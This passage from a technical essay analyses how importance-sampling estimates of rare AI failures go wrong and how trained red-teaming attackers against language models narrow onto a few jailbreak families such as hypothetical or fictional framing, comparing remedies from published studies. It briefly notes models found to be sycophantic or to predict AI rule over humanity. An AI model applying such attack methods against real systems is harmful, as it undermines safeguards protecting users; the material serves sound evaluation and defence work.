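The second part also covers the ratio calculated from the sample, which will probably look harmless. Arief and colleagues made this more precise in the longer version of the paper, showing that the sample's ratio is very likely to grow no faster than γ. (They call this ratio the relative error, although it is the square of the usual relative error, taken per draw.) For large γ the ratio is about 1.25γ, so the reported error gets only slightly worse while the true error grows exponentially.

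The size of the underestimate depends on k. If k is below 1, the tester has missed the more likely region, and the estimate captures a shrinking share of the failures as γ grows. If k is above 1, the missed region is the less likely one, and the estimate becomes nearly correct for large γ, even though its true variance is still exponentially large. At k = 3 or more, the missed region is so improbable that the variance is no longer exponentially large either. The theorem covers both disastrous and nearly harmless omissions, and the sample looks much the same in both cases.

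The theorem assumes one particular proposal and one particular shape of failure set. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, reached a similar conclusion for a much wider class of problems. They studied averages of many independent random quantities, with proposals that might be poorly chosen. They found that if the sample is too small, the estimate is close to the probability of only those failing inputs that a sample of that size can be expected to reach. If the sample is too small to reach any failures, the estimate is zero. As the sample grows, it can reach more of the failure set, and the estimate rises towards the true failure probability.

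In the worked example, the estimate rises in two steps. It gets close to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ within a few hundred draws, then stays there until the number of draws reaches the trillions. A tester who saw it level off would conclude that it had converged. Choi and Glynn warn against stopping when the sample variance is small relative to the squared mean, because that ratio can be small for a while before the sample reaches the inputs that matter most. They also find that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the relative entropy between the distribution of real failures and the proposal, which measures how poorly the proposal matches those failures. To calculate that number, a tester would have to know where all the failures are.

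In these examples somebody chose the bad proposal on purpose, but an algorithm can arrive at one by itself. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-dimensional test problem with three failure regions, the third of which is easy to overlook. An existing adaptive sampler, which repeatedly refitted its proposal to the failures it had found, missed the third region and gave a clearly biased estimate. Its proposal had light tails, meaning it gave very little probability to inputs far from its centres. A version with heavier tails was more likely to find the region.

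### When missing dominating points does no harm

Four of the researchers who proved the underestimation theorem also published what looks like the opposite result. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that a tester can often leave out the less likely dominating points and still get a good estimate. They wanted this result because finding every dominating point in a system with many input dimensions can take far more computing time than is available.

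They object to using variance as the test of a good estimator. The usual standard, called asymptotic efficiency, requires the ratio of variance to squared mean to grow more slowly than exponentially as failures become rarer. Meeting this standard guarantees an accurate estimate from a moderate number of draws, but an estimator can be accurate without meeting it. The variance may come almost entirely from an event so unlikely that no realistic run will contain it. If that event also contributes very little to the true probability, missing it barely affects the estimate's accuracy.

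Bai and colleagues began by rerunning one of Glasserman and Wang's own counterexamples. The task is to estimate the probability that the average of m independent random quantities, each with a mean of 0.5, is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The variance of an estimator that aims only at the upper side goes to infinity as m increases. Yet with 10,000 draws, this estimator gave much the same results as one that aimed at both sides. The lower side accounted for 0.8% of the probability at m = 10 and about two parts in a million at m = 30. When they drew ten million samples from the one-sided proposal, none reached the lower side.

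Their second experiment used a random walk with ten steps. Each step is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the event is the running total reaching a fixed height at any point. There are ten dominating points, one for each step at which the walk might be above the height. At the likeliest of these, the walk reaches the height only at the last step. Bai and colleagues estimated the probability with proposals centred on the likeliest point alone, then on the likeliest two, and so on up to all ten, using 10,000 draws each time. The table gives some of their estimates with 95% confidence intervals. The last row comes from a run of ten million draws using all ten points.

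| Dominating points used | Estimate at σ = 0.2 (× 10⁻⁸) | Estimate at σ = 0.3 (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.15 ± 0.52 | 3.11 ± 0.20 |
| 2 | 9.63 ± 0.52 | 3.31 ± 0.16 |
| 5 | 9.68 ± 0.80 | 3.20 ± 0.17 |
| 10 | 9.23 ± 1.12 | 3.20 ± 0.25 |
| Reference run | 9.51 ± 0.035 | 3.22 ± 0.009 |

With only one point, the estimates were within 4% of the reference values. Using all ten made the interval at σ = 0.2 about twice as wide, because most of the proposal's draws fell in unlikely parts of the failure set.

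The third experiment tested a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Bai and colleagues took one image that the network classified correctly, added random noise to each of its 784 pixels, and estimated the probability that the network would misclassify the noisy version. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week of computing, and there may be many more. Yet the estimate barely changed as the number of points in the proposal rose from 1 to 41. It also agreed with the plain sampling estimate at the noise levels where plain sampling could produce one.

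The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. For the digit network, nominal 95% intervals from the one-point proposal contained the true value only 87% to 89% of the time at three of the four noise levels. Using 100 points raised this to between 93% and 95%. In the random walk, the one-point intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time, and using all ten points did not consistently improve this.

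### Probabilistic efficiency

To explain these results, Bai and colleagues proposed a standard called *probabilistic efficiency*, which is based on how close the estimate is likely to be to the true value rather than on its variance. The standard uses a bound on the estimate's relative error that holds with a chosen high probability, such as 95%. An estimator is *strongly* probabilistically efficient if this bound shrinks to zero as failures become rarer, while the number of draws grows more slowly than exponentially. It is *weakly* probabilistically efficient if the bound only stays below 100%, so that the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

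They then give conditions under which an incomplete proposal meets the strong standard. Divide the failure set into a part that the proposal covers, with probability p₁ in real use, and a part that it neglects, with probability p₂. As failures become rarer:

- the neglected part must become a negligible share of the total, so that p₂/(p₁ + p₂) goes to zero
- the proposal must be asymptotically efficient for the covered part on its own
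- the chance that any draw lands in the neglected part must go to zero

The third condition requires the sampler to miss the neglected failures, which rules out the rare run in which one huge weight ruins the estimate. Under these conditions, the relative error is at most a sampling error for the covered part plus the neglected share, p₂/(p₁ + p₂). The tester can roughly judge the size of the sampling error from the sample and reduce it by drawing more. More draws don't change the neglected share, and in a typical run the sample contains no information about it.

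Bai and colleagues use this to prove that, in a standard mathematical setting with finitely many dominating points, centring the proposal on the most likely one is enough. If several points tie for most likely, the proposal must include all of them. The proof works because, as failures become rarer, the probability around each less likely point shrinks exponentially faster than the probability around the most likely one.

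### Reconciling the two results

In both results, if the sampler never reaches part of the failure set, the estimate converges to the probability of the rest. The resulting error can be negligible or severe, depending on how much probability the sampler missed.

Suppose the tester in the worked example had found the lower region instead and sampled from N(−3.5, 1). A draw would have the same chance as before of reaching the other region, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The estimate would settle near 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, 12% too low instead of 88% too low. The reported relative error would be 2.0%, compared with 2.1% for the bad proposal. Anyone comparing the two runs could see that one estimate was larger, but a tester who had made only one run couldn't tell whether its estimate was 12% or 88% too low.

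Bai and colleagues rely on the sampler being centred on the most likely failing input. They could be sure of this in their experiments because they had a formula for the failure set or used an optimisation method that finds the most likely point first. A search that treats the system as a black box usually can't guarantee this. The failures it finds depend on its starting points and scoring, and rewarding an attacker for making the system fail does not by itself favour failures that are common in real use.

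The random-walk and digit experiments are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the samplers didn't really miss the omitted parts. In the random walk, the nine omitted points accounted for 15% to 26% of the failure probability, enough that an estimate without them would have been visibly low. But 39 to 141 of every 10,000 draws from the one-point proposal still landed in their parts of the failure set and received suitable weights. For the digit network, the omitted points accounted for about a fifth of the failure probability, and almost 1% of the draws reached their parts of the set.

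The ten parts of the random walk's failure set join up. A walk that reaches the height at step nine is often still above it at step ten, so samples aimed at the last step also cover much of what happens just before. By the definition used here, these failures form one mode with ten dominating points. The experiment shows that a proposal doesn't need a separate centre for every dominating point of a mode it already covers, but not that a sampler can safely leave out a separate mode.

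Bai and colleagues rechecked the conditions with the neglected part defined more narrowly, as only the failing inputs whose weights would inflate the variance. In the random walk, these inputs accounted for at most about two parts in 100 million of the failure probability, and there was less than a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 draws would include one. So the sampler missed some failures, but their probability was far too small to affect the estimate.

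Another version of the random walk is closer to the case that should worry a tester. The event is that the walk goes too far in either direction, so it has two separate regions with equal probability. Bai and colleagues aimed the proposal at only one of them, and at all six values of σ the estimate was about half the true value. At σ = 0.2, the estimate was 9.43 × 10⁻⁸ with an interval of ± 0.63 × 10⁻⁸, when the true value was about 19 × 10⁻⁸. The estimator meets the weak standard, since half the true value is the right order of magnitude, but its narrow interval fell far from the true value.

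The strong standard doesn't prevent this either, because it describes only what happens as failures become ever rarer. In a cautionary example from Bai and colleagues, the system fails at 4 or more standard deviations above the mean and at 4.04 or more below it. The upper region is more likely, so aiming at it alone satisfies the theorem. But at this level of rarity the lower region is still 84% as likely as the upper one, so a run of 1,000 draws would almost certainly underestimate the failure probability by about 46%.

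They consider an error of this size arguably acceptable, and for some purposes it is. A developer who wants to know whether a system fails once in a million uses or once in a thousand can tolerate a factor of two. They also recommend the older, variance-based standard wherever a tester can find all the dominating points, and intend their own for problems where this is impossible. Their method also has the drawback of relying on a moderate sample size. A tester who is unsure of a result from ordinary importance sampling can draw more samples, but with an incomplete proposal, a much larger sample may include points from the neglected part and produce a wildly inaccurate estimate. They call for new diagnostic methods to detect this kind of underestimate.

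Choi and Glynn take a similar middle position. A proposal aimed at the likelier of two regions can have infinite variance and still do better in practice than plain sampling, so they argue that the best estimator depends on the computing budget and the accuracy required. Like Bai and colleagues, they assume in their example that the tester knows which region is likelier.

### Many small modes

A tester who finds the most likely failure mode can still underestimate the failure probability if there are many others. Suppose a system has one failure mode with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 500 separate modes with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each. The tester finds only the most likely one and accounts for all of its probability, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶. Each missed mode is a hundred times less likely than the one found, so each looks safe to ignore. But their combined probability is 500 × 10⁻⁸, or 5 × 10⁻⁶.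 The true failure probability is 6 × 10⁻⁶, six times the estimate.

This is consistent with the theorem about the single likeliest point. If every failure probability were squared, the largest mode would have a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 500 would have 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ between them, which is less than 5% of the total. With a fixed number of modes, the likeliest one eventually accounts for nearly all of the failure probability as failures become rarer in this way. But a real system has one particular level of rarity, at which the number of modes can matter more than the differences in their probabilities.

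At the highest noise level that Bai and colleagues analysed in this way for the digit network, the ten likeliest dominating points accounted for about 92% of the failure probability. The other points, of which there were at least 90, accounted for the remaining 8%. At the lowest noise level, where failures were about 37 times rarer, their share fell to under 4%. The small contributions never came close to outweighing the largest one, but this was a small network tested on random variations of one image. A chatbot has to deal with whatever its users type, and its failures may have many more unrelated causes.

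A tester would need about 300 million plain samples for a 95% chance of seeing a particular one of the 500 small modes, but only about 600,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. That one failure would be enough to show that the estimate had left something out.

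## Why optimised attackers settle on few failure modes

An attacker optimised to cause failures usually comes to rely on the few kinds it can cause most reliably. The main reason is the objective testers give it, though a search can also lose failure modes by chance. Since 2025, researchers have measured this narrowing in attackers on language models and tested several remedies. Some only vary the wording of the attacks, while others make the attacks cover more kinds of failure.

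### Rewarding success alone

Suppose that a tester wants to find one failure in as few tests as possible. If the tester draws inputs from q, the probability that a test ends in failure is

s = Σ q(x) f(x),

and the search takes 1/s tests on average. Since s is an average of the values of f(x), it can't exceed the largest of them. The quickest search therefore repeats the one input that is most likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues state this as a proposition and leave the proof to the reader.

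Most trained attackers have a similar objective. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes an attack, the target system replies, a classifier scores the reply, and an algorithm adjusts the attacker to make high-scoring attacks more likely. If the score measures only success, the average reward is Σ q(x) r(x), where q(x) is the probability that the attacker writes attack x and r(x) is that attack's success rate. Moving probability from one attack to a more successful one always raises this average. If one failure mode succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, the average is highest when the attacker never uses the second. If both succeed 90% of the time, every split between them gives the same average, so the objective does not correct a drift towards one of them.

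The training algorithm can make this worse. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same task. The algorithm scores each attack by subtracting the group's average reward from the attack's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one success, the successful attack scores about 3.9 and the others about −0.26, so training strongly favours whatever worked. If all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group, even if all 16 used the same approach. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing in its experiments to this kind of objective, which rewards any approach that works reliably and gives no incentive to try others.

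The objective also leaves out p. The failure that is easiest to trigger may not be the most likely one in use, so an attacker can settle on a mode that users almost never meet. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained generated questions about invisibility, which presumably few users ask a chatbot.

### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers usually build an attacker from an ordinary language model and penalise it for moving too far from that model, partly to keep the attacks readable. If the starting model produces attacks with distribution q₀, the training maximises

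Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖q₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(q‖q₀) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/q₀(x)] is the relative entropy, which is zero if q equals q₀ and grows as they diverge.

A small increase in q(x) changes this objective by r(x) − β log[q(x)/q₀(x)] − β. At the maximum, this quantity must be the same for every attack, or the attacker could gain by moving probability from one to another. It follows that the best distribution is

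q*(x) ∝ q₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

a formula that Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, also give. The attacker keeps some chance of producing everything the starting model could produce, so no mode disappears completely. But the exponential greatly magnifies differences in success. Take the modes with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and suppose that the starting model uses them equally often. With β = 0.05, the first mode ends up e⁶, or about 400, times as common as the second.

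To estimate the failure probability, a tester should instead sample from a very different distribution, and the best one is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If the two modes are equally common in use, this distribution draws the first only 1.2 times as often as the second. If the second mode is 100 times as common in use, it accounts for more than 98% of the failure probability and should get about 80 times as many tests as the first. The trained attacker would still draw only one test in 404 from the second mode. A run of 1,000 tests would contain one or two failures from that mode on average, and about 23% of runs would contain none.

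A stronger penalty spreads the attacks more evenly across modes but makes them less successful. With β = 0.3, the first mode is only 2.7 times as common as the second, and the attacker's overall success rate falls from 90% to 82%. The penalty only keeps the attacker close to its starting model, so it doesn't bring back a mode that the starting model hardly ever produced, or account for how often users encounter each mode.

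Real training can also narrow further than the formula predicts. If both modes succeed 90% of the time, the best attacker uses them equally. An attacker that uses only the first has the same success rate and a relative entropy of log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.05, this lowers its score by 0.035, as much as a drop of 3.5 percentage points in success rate would. Keeping both modes therefore scores only slightly higher, and a noisy training run can easily end up with one.

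### Losing a mode by chance

Some older methods for finding rare failures work in stages. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of inputs, keeps those that came closest to failure, fits a new proposal distribution to them and repeats. Multilevel splitting keeps the inputs that have passed some threshold, makes altered copies of them and then raises the threshold. Both methods need a score for how close an input came to failure. Uesato and colleagues rejected such methods because their agents gave only a pass or a fail.

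Such methods can lose a mode by chance because each stage builds on the survivors of the one before. If a mode makes up 1% of the inputs that could survive, a sample of 100 survivors will miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). If the mode is just as promising as the rest and every stage draws 100 survivors at random from the copies of the previous 100, it will have disappeared after ten stages about 84% of the time. The sampler can then recover it only if an altered copy of some other input lands in it, which becomes less likely as the threshold rises.

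Keeping more survivors helps. With 1,000, the chance of losing the mode at the first stage is about one in 23,000. But keeping more survivors does not help if the score is misleading. If inputs in one mode look safe until just before they fail, the early stages will discard them every time.

Reinforcement learning has a milder form of the same problem, since the attacker learns from its own recent attacks. In Tava's three runs, each of the first three updates had only 40 to 82 successful attacks to learn from. A type of attack responsible for 1% of the successes would be missing from a batch of that size 44% to 67% of the time. The attacker could still produce it later, but by then the other types would have become more common.

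### What embedding distance measures

Researchers often measure the diversity of attacks with a sentence encoder, a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The usual diversity score is the average cosine distance over all pairs of attacks.

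This average barely changes when an attacker loses a rare mode. Suppose that attacks in the same mode are 0.2 apart on average and attacks in different modes are 0.6 apart. If 99% of the attacks belong to one mode and 1% to another, the average distance is 0.208. If the attacker then loses the second mode, the average falls only to 0.2, a change of about 4%. The lost mode could still be the one that causes most failures in use.

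The score can also be high when all the attacks concern the same kind of harm. Yun and colleagues found attackers whose prompts were far apart by cosine distance but mostly concentrated in a few categories of harm, so they added a second measure that labels each attack with a hazard category and compares the labels. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to measures based on embeddings or shared words, and instead counts how many combinations of hazard and attack style an attacker covers. Categories correspond more closely to failure modes than embedding distances do, but someone has to choose them in advance.

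### Experiments on narrowing

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported in June 2026 that attackers trained with GRPO collapsed onto a narrow set of approaches. In November, Tava, also at Microsoft, set out to reproduce the effect and measure it over time.

Tava's attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, and its target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. Each training round updated the attacker twice and then the target once, training the target to refuse attacks that had just succeeded. For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. It was rewarded only for attacks that a classifier judged successful, with a weak penalty for diverging from its starting model. The three runs of 12 rounds each produced 110,592 training attacks in total.

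To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other AdvBench requests. Tava averaged the embedding distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the untrained attacker's average, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Before training, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed only if the ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. No run met this standard after four or eight rounds, but all three did after 12.

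| After 12 rounds | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity compared with the untrained attacker | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after training | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Share of successes from the commonest attack family | 79% | 63% | 32% |

In two of the runs, diversity rose to 1.41 after one update and to 1.66 after two before it fell, so a tester who checked only at the start would have concluded that training was broadening the attacks. Over each whole run, lower diversity went with higher success, but both changed as training went on, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

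Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. Hypothetical framing accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Over the same periods, format transformation fell from 65% to 53% and then to 16%. The runs ended with different mixes of attacks. In run 1, hypothetical framing produced 79% of the successes, while in run 3 four families each produced between 17% and 32%. Yet the two runs had the same diversity ratio. The ratio and the family shares came from different sets of attacks, but the comparison still suggests that an embedding score can miss large differences in the types of attack used.

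Given eight attempts per request, the trained attackers succeeded on all 26 requests, while the untrained ones succeeded on between four and six. Because Tava had fixed the list of requests, training narrowed only the attackers' choice of how to attack each one.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Attacks became longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, which accounts for part of the fall. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the ratios to around 0.7, and their intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, measured all three runs on the same 26 requests, and left the reserved test requests unused. No person checked the family labels. Tava did no comparison runs with an unchanging target or a different training method, so the cause of the narrowing remains uncertain. Still, three runs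 with the same outcome, together with the earlier report from Bullwinkel and colleagues, are reasonable evidence that narrowing does occur in this kind of training.

Training a model against a narrow range of attacks may also leave it with a narrow defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target model alongside their attacker, and the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. For a collection of jailbreaks shared by internet users, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the attacker's limited range of attacks may explain the difference, though they didn't test this.

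Training need not narrow an attacker this much. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA also used GRPO in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), but gave the attacker much more detailed instructions. Each of the 36,220 training instructions named a goal and suggested a specific example of it or a way to disguise the request. Success on the goals used in training rose from 34% to 85%. Successful attacks from the best of the trained attackers were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's, and the trained attackers that succeeded more often were also more diverse. As in Tava's experiment, the attacker couldn't abandon what the tester had fixed, but Padmakumar and colleagues fixed more of each attack.

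### Adding randomness

One simple remedy is to reward the attacker for choosing words unpredictably. Entropy measures this unpredictability, and it is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many possible next words. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three attackers, each trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. One had no remedy, one received a bonus whenever its entropy fell too low, and one used a method that rebalances each update to keep entropy steady.

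| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the wording more varied and raised the embedding distance slightly, but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. The researchers read the attacks and found that the other two attackers nearly always used the same kind of fictional framing. The attacker with the bonus used a wider range of fictional and professional settings, but still hid every request inside a harmless-looking scenario. Increasing the maximum bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

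This is expected when the reward is for unpredictable words, because a model can raise its entropy by choosing freely among synonyms without changing its approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to reward variety in strategy or meaning.

### Rewarding novelty and sampling in proportion to reward

A novelty reward gives the attacker a higher score for attacks unlike its earlier ones, usually as measured by embeddings. The attacker can get this reward by finding new ways to ask for the same thing. Yun and colleagues tested one such attacker on small open-weight models. Its prompts were fairly far apart in cosine distance, but all the examples the paper prints from one experiment fall in the same hazard category, non-violent crimes.

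Novelty rewards can also destabilise training. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity reward to their method, some runs produced attackers that were both more diverse and more successful on goals they hadn't trained on, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

A different approach is to train the attacker to produce each attack in proportion to a reward, instead of maximising the reward. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, do this. Let R(x) = q₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The training minimises

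(log q(x) + log Z − log R(x))²,

where Z is a constant that the algorithm learns. This is zero for every attack only if q(x) = R(x)/Z. The method can also learn from stored attacks, which helps the attacker remember approaches that it has stopped using.

But R(x)/Z is the same distribution that the ordinary penalised objective favours. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would therefore still use the mode with a 90% success rate about 400 times as often as the one with 60%. The method helps with a different problem, where training drops one of several equally good modes. In Yun and colleagues' experiments it did better than a novelty reward, but the examples they print from it again all belong to one category, privacy.

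### Retraining the target

*Active Attacks* is Yun and colleagues' own remedy. They train an attacker, retrain the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then start again with a new attacker. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find others. After five rounds, they combine all the attacks they have collected. Training took about 6% longer than with a GFlowNet alone. The examples cover 6 of the 11 hazard categories their classifier recognises.

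Tava also kept retraining the target, but the attacks still narrowed. This may be because Tava's attacker continued from its previous state, whereas Yun and colleagues discard their attacker each time. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

To compare the methods, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 attacks from each, retrained a separate copy of the target on each collection, and attacked every copy with every method. The table shows averages over four target models.

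| Method that supplied the training attacks | Share of the same method's attacks resisted | Share of *Active Attacks* prompts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success alone | 99.98% | 45% |
| Novelty reward | 100% | 51% |
| GFlowNet | 98% | 72% |
| *Active Attacks* | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The imaginary chatbot had learned to handle only questions about invisibility, and the first three rows measure the same problem in real models. Models retrained on the success-only attacker's prompts resisted almost all of that attacker's prompts, but fewer than half of those from *Active Attacks*.

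The figures for *Active Attacks* itself call for more caution. Its inventors ran the comparison, and results for some targets varied widely between repetitions. A model that refused everything would score 100%, and the six general benchmarks Yun and colleagues ran on a retrained model don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests. The classifier's definition of harm is also broad. Yun and colleagues illustrate one of the six categories, specialised advice, with an ordinary question about treating a disease.

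About 89% of the final attacker's prompts worked on the original models, so the later attacks seem to reveal failures in the originals and not only in the retrained target. It is unclear whether the search missed failures in the five remaining hazard categories or there were none to find.

### Searching a grid of attack types

Quality-diversity search makes coverage an explicit goal. The tester draws up a grid of attack types, and the search tries to fill each cell with the most effective attack of that type. Wang and colleagues used a grid of 154 cells, combining 14 hazard categories with 11 attack styles. They trained four attackers, each assigned some of the styles, and rewarded an attack only to the extent that it both succeeded and belonged to the requested cell.

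They compared this with several other methods. Two of these, Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming, also search a grid but evolve individual prompts instead of training an attacker. The table shows the share of cells for which each method produced at least one attack.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Trained for success | 58% | 58% | 68% |
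| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Starting model taught to aim at a named cell | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training the attacker for success reduced coverage on all three targets, most clearly on Gemma. Much of the improvement from the new method seems to come from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. A model trained to follow such instructions, without reinforcement learning, covered slightly more cells than the GFlowNet.

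Coverage here counts a cell as filled even if the best attack in it didn't work. On Gemma, the best attacks in the filled cells averaged about 0.62 out of 1 for harmfulness, so 98% coverage does not mean the method found failures in 98% of the cells. When the researchers had a different model relabel the attack styles, their method still had the highest total score on every target.

This remedy spreads the search over different kinds of failure, as long as they appear in the grid. Two modes in the same cell count as one, and the search gets no credit for a failure that fits no category. Neither sycophancy nor calculator hacking, both of which OpenAI discovered too late, is among the grid's 14 hazards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of styles could change the results, and leave that to later work. A tester who wants to estimate a failure probability can best use a filled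 grid as a list of places to sample from, for instance with a mixture proposal.

A tester can also start from a large collection of known attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at Capital One, 2026) combined about 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics collected from the internet. An algorithm predicted which combinations would succeed and how uncertain each prediction was, then used both to choose the next combination. It never reused one that had already worked. Against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. The algorithm succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to favour exploration and 45.0% when set to favour exploiting what it had learned.

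Zymet and colleagues report that their method beat random combination on diversity as well as success. They measured diversity by the number of different requests used and by embedding similarity, so the result is better evidence of a broad search through documented requests than of a broad range of failures. Testers judged on attack success also have little reason to explore. In this study, choosing the exploration setting over the other would have lost them about two-thirds of their successes.

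### Searching over realistic questions

All of these attackers learn to write hostile prompts, so testers learn little from them about ordinary users. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a search over categories of ordinary questions. A category is a short description, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model proposes categories, and a second, trained on public records of real conversations, writes typical questions for each. The target answers them, and a third model scores how badly the answers break a principle, such as not being sexist. The category's score is the average over its questions, adjusted to steer the search away from questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

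Rahn and colleagues tried two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The second keeps a pool of the questions that have drawn the worst answers, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests variations on that description. Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found categories that drew worse answers than those found by random sampling with the same number of questions. Some results were hard to foresee. For example, one model was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity if the user asked about future technology in Chinese and wanted the answer as a list.

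This method keeps the questions within a category varied because it trains only the model that proposes categories, not the one that writes the questions. It doesn't guarantee variety among the categories, so the search could narrow to a few categories instead of a few prompts. Rahn and colleagues judged each search by the single best category it found, so a search that returned to the same category every time could score as well as one that found twenty.

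Categories of ordinary questions make failure rates easier to estimate, because a tester can count how often they occur in real traffic. The tester can then multiply a category's share of traffic by its failure rate to get its contribution to P. The search, however, ranks categories only by how badly the model does on them. A category that fails half the time but makes up one in ten million questions would rank above one that fails 5% of the time and makes up one in a thousand, although the second would cause a thousand times as many failures.

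## Sampling from a mixture that reaches every known mode

A tester who knows of several failure modes can give each its own share of the tests. The proposal distribution is then a *mixture*, and the tester draws each input from a randomly chosen component. If the components are in the right places, no failure can have a huge importance weight, and the tester can trust the error bar. Rare-event specialists know how to place the components when the inputs follow a simple distribution and a solver can search the whole system. Much recent work tries to do without the solver, but a chatbot meets neither condition.

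### Finding the dominating points one at a time

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, give a procedure that finds every dominating point. For inputs from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, it has five steps:

1. Find the likeliest failing input, a₁, by minimising (x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) over all the failing inputs.
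2. Exclude the half-space that a₁ accounts for, which contains every x with (a₁ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − a₁) ≥ 0.
3. Find the likeliest failing input that remains, exclude its half-space too, and repeat.
4. Stop when no failing input remains.
5. Sample from a mixture with one component per point. Each component is a copy of the deployment distribution, moved so that its centre is at the point. With r points, each component gets a share of 1/r.

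In the worked example, where the system fails at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.5, the search first finds −3.5 and excludes everything below it. It then finds 4, excludes everything above it, and stops.

The fourth step requires a proof that no failures remain. Bai and colleagues can get one because their models are piecewise linear or piecewise constant, such as random forests and networks of rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). For these models, each search becomes a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver either returns the most likely remaining failure or proves that there is none. When an ordinary black-box search finds nothing more, the tester can't tell whether no failures remain or the search got stuck.

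### Why the mixture bounds the weights

Take any failing input x. The search has excluded it, so it lies in the half-space of some point aᵢ. Let qᵢ be the component centred there. Since qᵢ supplies a fraction 1/r of the draws, the mixture gives x at least 1/r of the probability that qᵢ gives it. The importance weight therefore satisfies

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) ≤ r · p(x)/qᵢ(x) = r · e^(−I(aᵢ)) · e^(−sᵢ·(x − aᵢ)) ≤ r · e^(−I(aᵢ)),

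where I is the rate function and sᵢ is its gradient at aᵢ. The last step holds because sᵢ·(x − aᵢ) is never negative inside the half-space. A draw from one component may still land in another component's region, but this does no harm. The weight depends on the probability of x under the whole mixture, and the other component visits that region often.

In the worked example, the mixture draws half its inputs from N(4, 1) and half from N(−3.5, 1). No failure can now weigh more than 2e^(−6.125), or 0.0044. With N(4, 1) alone, any failure in the lower region weighed at least 3.6 billion. The relative error for 10,000 draws follows from the average squared contribution of a test:

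- upper region: 2e¹⁶ × P(Z ≥ 8) = 0.11 × 10⁻⁷
- lower region: 2e^(12.25) × P(Z ≥ 7) = 5.35 × 10⁻⁷
- total divided by the squared mean, (2.64 × 10⁻⁴)²: 7.8
- relative error: √((7.8 − 1)/10,000) = 2.6%

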